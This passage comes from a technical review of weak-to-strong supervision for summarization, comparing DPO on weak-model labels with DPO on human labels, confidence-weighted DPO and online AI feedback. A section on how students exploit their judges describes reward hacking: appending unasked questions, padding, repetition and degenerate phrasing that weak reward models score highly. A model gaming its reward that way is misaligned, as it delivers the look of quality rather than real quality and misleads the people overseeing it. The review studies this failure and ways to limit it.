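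The same problem affects their test of how many human labels the supervisor needs. They trained the supervisor on between a sixteenth and a half of the dialogue labels and the student on the remaining pairs. When the supervisor had a sixteenth, the student scored 4.31 on weak labels and 4.37 on human labels, so weak labels from a supervisor trained on few human labels worked nearly as well as a much larger number of human labels. But a student trained on human labels for only half the data scored 4.63, higher than the one with human labels for fifteen sixteenths of it. Extra human labels are unlikely to do harm, so differences of a few tenths are probably often noise.

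### Why wrong labels may do little harm

In the dialogue experiments, the supervisor's label differed from the human label on 39.4% of pairs, yet its student did at least as well as one trained on human labels. To investigate this, Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter student only on pairs where the two labels matched, and then only on pairs where the labels differed. For comparison, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same rate of disagreement but no pattern to the errors. Before fine-tuning, the student's gold reward was about 2.2.

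| Pairs used for training | Gold reward, supervisor's labels | Gold reward, randomly reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human ones | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict the human ones | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Random errors were much more harmful than the supervisor's errors. Removing the random errors raised the gold reward by 0.66, while removing the supervisor's errors made almost no difference. Training only on the supervisor's errors still improved the student by about 1.8 points. Part of that gain probably comes from the fine-tuning step, in which the student learns to write replies that are often good, even though a person preferred the alternative.

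The supervisor's errors fell mostly on close calls, which explains much of the difference. Under the human labels, the preferred reply scored 1.52 higher than the other on average. Reversing 39.4% of those labels at random would shrink the gap to about $1.52 \times (0.606 - 0.394) = 0.32$. Under the supervisor's labels the gap was 1.23, about four fifths of the gap under the human labels. The replies the supervisor chose were also nearly as good as those people chose, with average scores of 5.63 and 5.77. But these figures depend on the gold reward model, and would overstate the supervisor's quality if the two models shared a bias that people don't have.

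Tao and Li offer another explanation, that human labels are similarly imperfect, which is true but probably not enough to explain the result. Suppose that every pair has a better text and that two people agree 75% of the time because each picks the better one about 85% of the time. If errors are independent, a supervisor that matches human labels 60.6% of the time picks the better text only about 65% of the time, so its labels contain more than twice as many errors as the human ones. If models trained on its labels do as well as those trained on human labels, its errors must be less harmful or its labels must have some other advantage. One possible advantage, which nobody has tested on summaries, is consistency, since the supervisor applies one standard to every pair while human labels mix the tastes of many people.

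Research on deliberately corrupted labels gives some support for the idea that DPO tolerates errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports that reversing 40% of the labels in the same dialogue dataset lowered DPO's average win rate over ten runs only from 84.5% to 79.6%. But Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found that additional errors do more damage when more of the labels are already wrong. Adding ten percentage points of errors lowered performance by less than ten points when under 30% of the labels were wrong, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were wrong. Training still helped with 45% wrong labels but did harm when the labels were random.

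Weak supervisors contradict people on roughly 40% of TL;DR pairs, which is close to the point where the damage accelerates. Small differences in accuracy between supervisors could therefore have large effects on students. Gao, Alon and Metzler also found that three types of error did similar harm when they were equally frequent. This conflicts with Tao and Li's result, unless a trained supervisor's errors are unlike all three. Researchers still commonly test DPO variants meant to tolerate errors by reversing labels at random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, describes tests on TL;DR with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels reversed. If Tao and Li are right, such tests poorly predict how these methods would handle a weak model's labels.

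### A re-run with weaker results

Afzali and colleagues repeated Tao and Li's method, including its use of implicit rewards to label pairs, to compare it with their own. They trained OPT students on labels from OPT-125M and Qwen2.5 students on labels from Qwen2.5-0.5B. On TL;DR, they measured GRA. A GRA of 50% means that DPO left the student no better than its SFT baseline.

| Student | GRA, weak labels | GRA, human labels | Difference |
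|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 44.7% | 53.7% | −9.0 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 51.6% | 52.6% | −1.0 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 50.2% | 57.5% | −7.3 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 53.5% | 57.0% | −3.5 |
| **OPT average** | **50.0%** | **55.2%** | **−5.2** |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.7% | 51.8% | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 56.1% | 55.0% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.2% | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% | 64.2% | +0.6 |
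| **Qwen2.5 average** | **58.7%** | **58.1%** | **+0.6** |

The OPT results directly challenge those of Tao and Li, who used the same supervisor and the same four student sizes. In the re-run, students trained on weak labels did worse than those trained on human labels at every size and, on average, no better than the SFT baseline. The smallest student, which had benefited most from weak labels in the original study, got worse.

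The two studies used the same gold reward model for TL;DR but measured different things with it. Tao and Li compared the finished students' average scores. Afzali and colleagues counted how often each finished student beat its own SFT baseline. Those baselines differ because one was trained on the summaries that people chose and the other on the summaries that the supervisor chose. For example, human labels might take a student from a baseline score of 3.0 to a final score of 3.8, while weak labels take it from 3.6 to 4.0. The weak labels would then give the better final student, as Tao and Li found, but the human labels would probably give the higher GRA, as Afzali and colleagues found. Both OPT results could therefore be correct. Neither study reports the baselines' average scores on TL;DR, which would show whether this explains the different results.

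GRA has another weakness when the baseline is poor. Afzali and colleagues show three examples of TL;DR output from an SFT baseline. In one, the baseline wrote only that it was an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content. In another, it repeated its instructions and the whole post. Any training that stopped this behaviour would raise GRA, whether or not it taught the student to write better summaries.

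A difference in label quality could also explain the conflict, but this explanation fits the dialogue results badly. OPT-125M's dialogue labels were barely better than chance in the re-run, and if its TL;DR labels were equally close to random, GRA should be about 50%. Yet OPT students trained on the weak dialogue labels averaged 61.2% GRA, slightly above the 59.9% for human labels. Either those weak labels were better than their agreement with people suggests, or DPO was raising GRA for some other reason, such as repairing broken output.

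The original study also used a larger share of the human labels to train the supervisor (50%, compared with 30% in the re-run). This difference probably matters less, because in Tao and Li's dialogue test, a supervisor trained on a quarter of the labels gave almost the same result as one trained on half, with gold rewards of 4.78 and 4.84.

A more plausible cause is the length of training. Tao and Li ran DPO for one pass through the pairs, while Afzali and colleagues ran it for five, with the same learning rate and $\beta$. Burns and colleagues had seen large students begin to fit their supervisors' errors within a single pass. Four more passes would give an OPT student more opportunity to fit such errors, and would do more harm with weak labels than with human labels, which contain fewer errors. Neither DPO study varied the number of passes on TL;DR.

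Chance can explain the Qwen differences but probably not the largest OPT ones. Afzali and colleagues report single runs because of the computation required. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* reports standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points in DPO's win rate on dialogue over ten runs. If GRA varies about as much, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference between two single runs, but probably not one of 7 or 9 points. When GPT-4 judges the largest students, human labels also do better in the OPT family (55.7% to 52.8%), and weak labels do slightly better in the Qwen family (81.8% to 80.8%).

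The Qwen results and the original OPT results both suggest that weak labels can work nearly as well as human labels on summaries, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that weak labels are better. The result with OPT-125M seems to depend on details of training and measurement that nobody has isolated. Tao and Li have published their code, but Afzali and colleagues' project page lists theirs as coming soon, so outsiders can't yet compare the two.

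### Weighting pairs by the supervisor's confidence

In the method described so far, a label that the supervisor was almost certain about counts as much as one it nearly decided the other way. Afzali and colleagues changed this. They turn the gap between their scoring head's two scores into a weight:

$$C(x,y^+,y^-) = 2\Big(\sigma\big(s_w(x,y^+) - s_w(x,y^-)\big) - 0.5\Big).$$

Because $y^+$ is the summary with the higher score, the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives a value between 0.5 and 1, and the weight lies between 0 and 1. They then multiply each pair's DPO loss by its weight:

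$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = C(x,y^+,y^-)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The method is called confidence-weighted DPO (CW-DPO). Suppose the supervisor gives Summary A of the roommate post a score of 1.2 and Summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the sigmoid of the gap is 0.69 and the weight is 0.38. A pair for another post, with a gap of only 0.1, gets a weight of 0.05. At the start of training, the roommate pair therefore has almost eight times as much influence as the other pair.

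If the supervisor's probabilities are accurate, the formula gives the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. Out of 100 pairs with a gap of 0.8, about 69 would have the right label and 31 the wrong one, so each pair gets a weight of 0.38. Afzali and colleagues call the weight "well-calibrated" because it stays between 0 and 1, but calibration normally means that labels given with 69% confidence are right 69% of the time. They don't report testing this. One of their dialogue examples has a weight of 0.9999, although neither reply has much to do with the user's question about avoiding taxes.

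The idea came from an experiment on dialogue, in which Afzali and colleagues labelled the pairs with the scoring head and trained students on only the 30% with the largest score gaps. Averaged over three versions of the data, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student reached a GRA of 70.0%, against 66.7% with all the weak labels and 65.7% with human labels. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 66.9%, against 60.8% with all the weak labels and 60.4% with human labels. The best cutoff for selecting pairs varied between datasets, but weighting avoids having to choose one because it keeps every pair. Across the same students and datasets, weighting averaged 72.3%, against 68.5% for keeping the top 30%.

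On TL;DR, the weighted method did better than Tao and Li's at every student size.

| Student | GRA, CW-DPO | Compared with plain weak labels | Compared with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 59.5% | +14.8 | +5.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 59.1% | +7.5 | +6.5 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 57.7% | +7.5 | +0.2 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 56.6% | +3.1 | −0.4 |
| **OPT average** | **58.2%** | **+8.2** | **+3.0** |
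| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.3% | +6.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 62.7% | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.4% | +4.3 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 66.0% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| **Qwen2.5 average** | **63.4%** | **+4.7** | **+5.3** |

CW-DPO's lead over plain weak labels could come from its weights or from its supervisor, since the two methods use different supervisors. CW-DPO gets its labels from a scoring head, which was about 10 points more accurate than the implicit rewards in Afzali and colleagues' dialogue tests. Training students on the scoring head's labels without weights would isolate the effect of the weights, but they report no such result for TL;DR. They also tested a third kind of supervisor on TL;DR, which reads both summaries together. With weights, its labels gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student a GRA of 62.2%, compared with 60.1% for plain weak labels and 64.4%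 for the scoring head with weights.

The dialogue experiments do include that missing comparison, but the size of the gain from weighting is uncertain. On the combined dialogue data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 63.2% with the scoring head's labels unweighted and 75.2% with weights. Most of that 12-point gap could come from some unreported difference between the two sets of runs, because the paper gives two results for what appears to be the same student trained on human labels, 61.8% beside the unweighted result and 71.1% beside the weighted one. Tao and Li also replaced their DPO-trained supervisor with an ordinary reward model on dialogue, and the student's gold reward barely changed, from 4.84 to 4.86.

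In both families, the advantage of weak labels over human labels shrinks as the student grows. Afzali and colleagues point out that larger students have stronger SFT baselines, which leaves less room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GRA of Qwen students trained on human labels rose from 51.8% to 64.2% over the same range of sizes, so the larger students did have room to improve. The smallest student also benefited most in Tao and Li's TL;DR results. This pattern is discouraging for weak-to-strong training, which is meant to supervise students much larger than the supervisor. When OPT-125M labelled data for a 13-billion-parameter student, about 100 times its size, the weighted labels only matched human ones.

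Afzali and colleagues also applied the weights to two alternatives to DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains towards a fixed gap between the two summaries instead of widening it indefinitely, and robust DPO (rDPO) corrects for an assumed share of wrong labels. These are the GRAs on TL;DR for the largest students:

| Student and method | Human labels | Plain weak labels | Weighted weak labels |
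|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion parameters, IPO | 53.3% | 49.7% | 54.6% |
| OPT, 13 billion, rDPO | 54.2% | 47.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, IPO | 61.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, rDPO | 67.0% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The weighted labels ranked first in all four cases. With plain weak labels, rDPO left the OPT student slightly worse than its SFT baseline. The label error rate assumed in rDPO may have been too low. Afzali and colleagues set it to 10%, but weak supervisors disagree with people on about 40% of TL;DR pairs.

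GPT-4's judgments are similar but less uniform. Across DPO, IPO and rDPO, the weighted method had a higher win rate than human labels in five of six TL;DR comparisons. Against plain weak labels, it won four, tied one and lost one. Afzali and colleagues also split the test posts into three groups to measure how much the results vary. For the largest students trained with DPO, the standard deviation of GRA across the groups ranged from 1.9 to 5.3 points. In this check, the 13-billion-parameter OPT student averaged 53.9% with weighted labels, almost 3 points below its main result, so its small deficit against human labels could be larger than the main table shows.

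Most of the remaining tests, including those of different weighting formulas and different shares of human labels, used only dialogue. A formula that gave every pair a weight of at least 0.5 did about 3 points worse than the version above, which suggests that it helps to ignore the least certain labels almost completely. CW-DPO also beat the simpler option of running DPO directly on the human-labelled pairs, at every share of human labels that Afzali and colleagues tried. This is the comparison that matters most to someone with a limited labelling budget, but there is no equivalent test on TL;DR.

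The TL;DR experiments compare CW-DPO, whose supervisor learned from 30% of the human labels, with training the student on all of them. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student reached 59.5% with CW-DPO and 54.2% with all the human labels. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 64.4% and 63.4%, a difference that a second run could easily reverse. The paper's more striking claim, that 20% of the human labels are enough to beat the full set, is based on dialogue, where CW-DPO had a GRA of 70.3% against 69.7% for the full set.

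## Feedback from small annotators and reward models during training

A student that trains on fixed pairs gets no feedback on its own summaries. Researchers can provide this feedback by judging new summaries as the student writes them throughout training.

Feedback collected during training can correct faults that don't appear in the fixed pairs. For example, if the student often omits the question at the end of a post, but every summary in the pairs includes it, no label will penalize the omission. Such feedback also risks over-optimization, and the risk is probably greater when the judge is weak.

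Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that visibly changing a model's behaviour took about 2,000 training steps and 256,000 samples, almost three times the number of human comparisons in the TL;DR training set. People could hardly supply that many judgements, but a small annotator could do so cheaply, if its judgements are good enough.

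### Three ways to judge fresh summaries

The usual way is to train a reward model first and let it do the judging. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 label the TL;DR comparison pairs and kept each label as a probability instead of rounding it to a choice. If the annotator prefers Summary A with probability $p$, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss on the pair is

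$$-p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The annotator in the earlier example narrowly favoured A, with a probability of 0.55. The loss on that pair is lowest when A scores 0.2 higher than B. If the label had only marked A as better, training would have kept widening the gap between the scores. Probabilities therefore let the reward model learn which pairs the annotator rated as close.

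Lee and colleagues then trained the student with reinforcement learning against the reward model. They used a KL penalty and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, which makes a summary more likely if it scores higher than a separate model predicted. The annotator isn't used during this stage, so even a very large one is practical. But the reward model stays fixed while the student's writing changes, so it becomes what Lee and colleagues call "stale".

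Their alternative, direct scoring, removes the reward model. The annotator reads a post and one summary, and the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues take the annotator's probability for each of the ten scores and compute the average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y).$$

If an annotator gives Summary A a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 5 with probability 0.2, the summary's score is the weighted average, 6.9. The reward is this score rescaled to between −1 and 1. The annotator has to score every summary the student writes in training, so Lee and colleagues used a small one to save computation.

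Guo and colleagues kept the comparison of two summaries but moved it into the training loop. At each step of online DPO, the student writes two summaries of a post, the annotator compares them in both orders, and the student takes one DPO step on the resulting pair. The updated student then writes the next pair. The loss is the same as in ordinary DPO, which they call offline DPO, and there is again no reward model that could become outdated as the student changes.

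### A same-size annotator and human judges

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS, fine-tuned on TL;DR summaries, as the student model and trained it in four ways. Three raters ranked each set of summaries from the four trained students and the SFT baseline.

| Source of the feedback | What scored the student's summaries | Win rate over the SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Reward model built from PaLM 2 XS | 73% |
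| Labels from PaLM 2 L | Reward model built from PaLM 2 XS | 71% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 XS | Reward model built from PaLM 2 XS | 68% |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS itself | 74% |

Training on the smallest annotator's labels gave most of the benefit of training on the largest one's. The difference between their win rates, 68% and 71%, is not statistically significant, but the p-value of 0.07 leaves room for a real effect. Repeated evaluations also vary by about this much, since training on PaLM 2 L's labels with the same prompt gave a win rate of 71% in the main experiment and 67% in a separate test of prompts. Longer summaries account for part of each of these win rates.

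The three reward models differ by up to 13 points in accuracy, but their students' win rates differ by at most 5 points. Even a weak reward model may be able to detect many of the improvements over the SFT baseline.

All three reward models were built from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study. The student therefore learned from PaLM 2 L's labels only through a small reward model, which may have missed some distinctions the larger annotator could make. A larger reward model might have widened the gap between the two annotators, so the experiment can't show that the annotator's size hardly matters.

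Training a student with direct scores from PaLM 2 XS worked significantly better than using a reward model trained on the same annotator's labels. When raters compared summaries from the two students side by side, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses information when it learns from an annotator's labels, and that it becomes outdated as the student changes during training. A third possible explanation is that a prompt with only one summary avoids PaLM 2 XS's position bias. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the direct scores agree with human choices, which would help to separate these explanations.

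A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of the student trained with it. When PaLM 2 L labelled the data, a detailed prompt produced more accurate labels than a simple one, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate. After reinforcement learning, raters still preferred the detailed prompt's student to the simple prompt's 59% of the time. This result favours judging a supervisor by its labels or by the finished student, but only two students were compared.

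Adding labels from PaLM 2 L to the human labels didn't help either. A student trained with a reward model that used both beat its baseline 71% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 74% for human labels alone in the same evaluation.

The annotator was the same size as the student, which doesn't make it weaker. Both were versions of PaLM 2 XS, but the annotator was tuned to follow instructions and the student to write summaries, so each had training that the other lacked. The result shows that an annotator doesn't have to be larger than the student to improve it. It is less informative about smaller annotators, which may miss distinctions that the student can already make.

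Lee and colleagues also relied on judges other than the small annotator to choose the final version of each student. Reinforcement learning produced many versions, and they picked four with high rewards. They then used a general-purpose language model to compare each version's summaries with the baseline's, read a dozen examples themselves, and chose the best. In a real case of weak supervision, a judge better than the annotator might not be available to make that choice.

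### Online DPO with annotators of three sizes

Guo and colleagues also used PaLM 2 XS as the student on TL;DR, but varied the size of the annotator that judged the student's newly generated pairs of summaries. Gemini Pro, another Google model, then compared the online DPO student's summaries with four alternatives. The table shows how often it preferred the student's summaries.

| Compared with | XS annotator | S annotator | L annotator |
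|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 82.31% | 86.93% | 95.24% |
| Offline DPO on human labels | 35.8% | 46.71% | 82.12% |
| Reinforcement learning with PaLM 2 L's labels | 41.3% | 52.45% | 82.38% |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 50.44% | 63.89% | 87.46% |

All three annotators improved the student greatly over its baseline, which was the easiest comparison. With the XS annotator, online DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning from human labels and clearly worse than offline DPO on human labels. Fresh feedback from the smallest annotator was therefore less useful than human feedback on old pairs, at least according to Gemini Pro.

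Human raters saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated online DPO with the XS annotator 3.41 on average, offline DPO 3.46 and reinforcement learning from human labels 3.38. Online DPO with the L annotator scored 3.95. Gemini Pro matched human labels on only 69% of TL;DR pairs, and it judged with the same instructions as the annotators, so it may favour qualities that the annotators had rewarded. The 82% from Gemini Pro is not comparable with the 68–74% from Lee and colleagues' raters.

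Annotator size mattered much more here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that PaLM 2 L judged the student's summaries directly, instead of providing labels to train a small reward model. Guo and colleagues partly tested this explanation by running online DPO with the reward model they had trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. That student did better than one trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but won less than 30% of comparisons with the student that PaLM 2 L had judged directly.

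They attribute the gap to staleness. But they followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure, so their reward model was probably also built from PaLM 2 XS, and much of the gap could come from replacing a large judge with a small one. Lee and colleagues' comparison of direct scoring with a reward model is cleaner because both judges were the same size, and direct scoring's 60% win rate suggests that using a reward model causes a smaller loss in quality.

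The offline DPO student improved quickly, then dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps as it overfitted the fixed pairs. The online student with the L annotator kept improving. Even when Guo and colleagues compared the best version of each, human raters preferred the online student in 64% of cases and the offline one in 8%, with the rest tied. This is strong evidence for fresh feedback from an annotator much larger than the student, whereas weak-to-strong training uses an annotator weaker than the student.

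Their only test with an annotator smaller than the student was on helpful dialogue, with PaLM 2 S as the student. Trained with feedback from PaLM 2 XS, the student beat its SFT baseline in 77% of comparisons and offline DPO in 59%, again as judged by Gemini Pro. With feedback from PaLM 2 L, the figures were 92% and 89%. A weaker annotator can therefore improve a stronger student. In this test, its feedback also worked better than human labels on fixed pairs, although it had worked worse than them on TL;DR with a smaller student. The two tests differ in task, student and human labels, so the result may not carry over to summaries.

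Guo and colleagues argue that a small annotator has an easier task than the student model it supervises, because choosing between two texts is easier than writing a good one. This probably explains why small annotators help at all. Their advantage may shrink as the student improves, because the choice gets harder when both texts are good.

### How a student exploits its judge

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximation that helps to explain why training against a flawed judge often improves a student at first and harms it later. For one small training step, the change in the average true quality of the student's output is roughly

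$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,q(x,y)\,A_w(x,y)\,\big].$$

Here $q(x,y)$ is the true quality of summary $y$ of post $x$, and $A_w(x,y)$ is the judge's score for that summary minus its average score for the student's current summaries of the same post. The constant $\eta$ sets the step size.

Suppose the student writes Summary A and Summary B of the roommate post equally often, and their true qualities are 6 and 2. If the judge scores them 0.5 and 0.1, $A_w$ is +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, and the average product of $A_w$ and true quality is 0.4. A judge that reversed the scores would give −0.4. If a judge ranks such pairs correctly on 60% of posts and reverses the scores on the rest, the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. The student still improves, but only a fifth as fast as with a perfect judge.

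The same formula shows why progress can stop. As training removes the bad summaries that the judge recognizes, a larger share of the remaining differences in score comes from the judge's errors. Once the average product turns negative, further training makes the summaries worse. Ye and Benton observed that the correlation between a weak judge's scores and a better judge's scores fell during training. In some runs, quality declined while the correlation was still positive, so the approximation does not reliably predict a decline.

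The student learns to exploit its judge's particular errors. To look for such errors, Stiennon and colleagues appended "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the summary with the added question 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 26% of the time. Most TL;DR posts are about relationships and many end with a request for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that good summaries end with a question. Lee and colleagues noticed that several summaries from the student trained on PaLM 2 L's labels similarly ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post asked no such question.

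Reward models tend to prefer longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward models preferred the edited versions. When an edit lengthened a summary, the reward models preferred the edited version about as often as people did. When an edit shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the smaller reward model did so only 64% of the time and the larger one 66%.

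A larger reward model can be worse at penalizing repetition. The small model wrongly preferred a post's title repeated twice to the title alone in 15% of cases, and the large one did so in 42%. A student trained against the larger model would therefore be rewarded for repetition more often.

Some exploits are easy to remove. Lee and colleagues found that student models trained by reinforcement learning often ended their summaries with extra periods or spaces, possibly because the reward models scored such summaries higher. The researchers deleted these characters before people saw the summaries, so this fault didn't affect the human win rates.

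With more training pressure, the whole summary gets worse. In Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimization experiment, labelers' preference for a student's summaries over the reference summaries rose and then fell as the student's KL distance from the SFT baseline grew. Their main models had distances of 14 and 18, but they also show output from a model at about 250. Its summary of a post about a roommate who secretly charged a friend rent begins "roommate stubbornly keeps pocketing roommate rent despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of this model's summaries repeat "despite tried reasonable compromise" or a close variant, whatever the post is about. They still convey the rough subject, which may be one reason the reward model kept scoring them highly.

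### Judges of different sizes

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If both trends hold, a reward model half the size needs about three times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on all the data approached the accuracy of a single person.

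These trends are steeper than the trend among Afzali and colleagues' weak supervisors. Stiennon and colleagues' estimate implies that a fourteenfold increase in size adds about 7 points, but such an increase added only 2 among the Qwen models. The two studies used different models and test pairs, so a developer can't assume that a somewhat larger supervisor will be noticeably more accurate.

Accuracy on old summary pairs also overstates how well a reward model can judge a trained student. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement separately for summary pairs from three of their models.

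| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | 1.3-billion reward model and a labeler | 6.7-billion reward model and a labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| SFT baseline, 6.7 billion | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

Both reward models were less accurate on the trained student's summaries, and the smaller one was only 7 points above chance. Agreement between labelers fell by about as much on these pairs, so the reward models may have done worse because two good summaries are harder to tell apart, rather than because the models had gone stale. However, the sample of labeler pairs for the trained student is small, with a standard error of 6 points, so staleness could still explain some of the decline.

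Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed human disagreement by treating a model's choices as correct. They trained this gold model, a preference model with 11 billion parameters, on OpenAI's summary comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. A preference model with 770 million parameters learned from the new labels, then judged a student of the same size on new summaries it generated during training. A second student trained offline, directly on the gold labels. Both students used IPO, a relative of DPO.

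The offline student had better labels than the online student, which received a small model's imitation of them. The online student still reached a higher peak in quality, as judged by the gold model, and generally did better at the same KL distance. Quality eventually fell for both students. The small model also became less accurate at judging pairs as the online student moved away from the original ones, although here too the new pairs may have been harder to judge.

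This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' result that fresh feedback from PaLM 2 XS worked less well than human labels on fixed pairs. The results may differ because of how the small judges were trained. Tang and colleagues' judge was trained on thousands of correct labels and matched the gold model on about 70–90% of its training pairs across four datasets. PaLM 2 XS was only given a prompt, and agreed with people on 63% of pairs. Fresh feedback can probably make up for a moderately worse judge but not a very poor one.

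Tang and colleagues adapted their design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also uses a gold model in place of people and relates the student's gold score to its KL distance from the starting model. Its scaling laws were not fitted on TL;DR, so they don't show how far a summarizer can safely move from its SFT baseline. The TL;DR experiments above also don't settle how well a small reward model would work with a much larger student. Stiennon and colleagues matched the reward model's size to the student's, as did Lee and colleagues.

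### Limiting the damage

The KL penalty is the standard protection, and its strength strongly affects how far the student moves from its starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter students against the same reward model. With the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.10, the student ended at a KL distance of 3.8. The distance was 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the penalty increased the distance fivefold. The right setting depends on the distance at which human preference for the student's summaries begins to fall, and finding that point takes reliable judgements of those summaries.

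A safe distance for one training method may not be safe for another. A simple alternative to reinforcement learning is to have the SFT baseline write $N$ summaries and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL distance from the baseline is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is only 5.2 when $N$ is 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that this method and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although PPO had moved farther from the baseline. Part of the distance that PPO travels is therefore neither useful nor harmful. Choosing among many samples needs no further training of the student, but it makes every finished summary far more expensive.

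Another option is to stop training before quality falls, but the weak judge's scores keep rising, so they don't show when to stop. Ye and Benton tested early stopping on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and on research plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The weak judge was a copy of the student model, and the expert was a stronger Claude model. They trained against the weak judge and had the expert check quality every 50 to 100 steps. Even with these checks, the best versions improved only 8% as much on stories, and 39% as much on research plans, as models trained directly on the expert's scores. The point at which quality began to fall also varied between runs, so a stopping point from one run can't be reused in the next. Once a student had over-optimized, the damage was difficult to reverse.

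Fresh labels address the cause more directly. Stiennon and colleagues collected human comparisons in several batches and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. About 12,000 of the comparisons used to train their final reward models include a summary from a student trained with PPO against the previous reward model. If that student had learned to add needless questions or strange phrases, labelers could rate those summaries lower, and the next reward model could learn from those ratings. The team improved other parts of the training at the same time, so they can't say how much the new comparisons helped.

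Direct scoring and online DPO get new judgements from the annotator at every step, which prevents errors that arise when a reward model scores unfamiliar text. But they can't correct a weak annotator's mistaken preferences. If PaLM 2 XS rates summaries higher when they end with a question, for example, it will do so in every new batch.

The feedback can be slightly out of date. Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new student on them. On summaries, this student did little better than one trained on the original pairs, even though it saw the same texts and labels as the online student. But when they shuffled the pairs only slightly, the student still performed well. A supervisor could therefore label summaries in moderately large batches, as long as the student hasn't changed much since it wrote them.

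In their main method, Ye and Benton train the student against a weak judge, collect an expert's written feedback and scores on the student's latest output, update the judge and continue training. When they updated only the judge's prompt, the student achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement, and on research plans it did no better than when the judge was never updated. When they fine-tuned the judge on the expert's feedback, the student achieved about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it on research plans with 10 times fewer. They ran each method only once or twice.

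The form of the feedback mattered too. When a judge was trained only to predict the expert's numerical score, the student over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update, although this judge received as much data as the most thoroughly trained version. Judges trained on the expert's written reasoning took much longer to be over-optimized. The reward models in the TL;DR experiments also output a single score, so they may share this weakness, but neither of Ye and Benton's tasks was summarization. Their expert was also stronger than the student. A weak supervisor could update a reward model just as often, but its feedback on the student's latest summaries would contain the supervisor's errors.

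## Training on summaries written by weaker models

A weak supervisor can also write summaries for the student to imitate. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the supervisor's summaries in place of human ones, and it needs no candidate summaries from other sources. But it requires a more capable supervisor than ranking does, because the student learns from whatever the supervisor writes.

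### Imitation token by token

For a post $x$ and a supervisor's summary $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the summary before token $t$. At each position, the student predicts the next token from the post and the summary so far. The loss is larger when the student gave the supervisor's token a lower probability.

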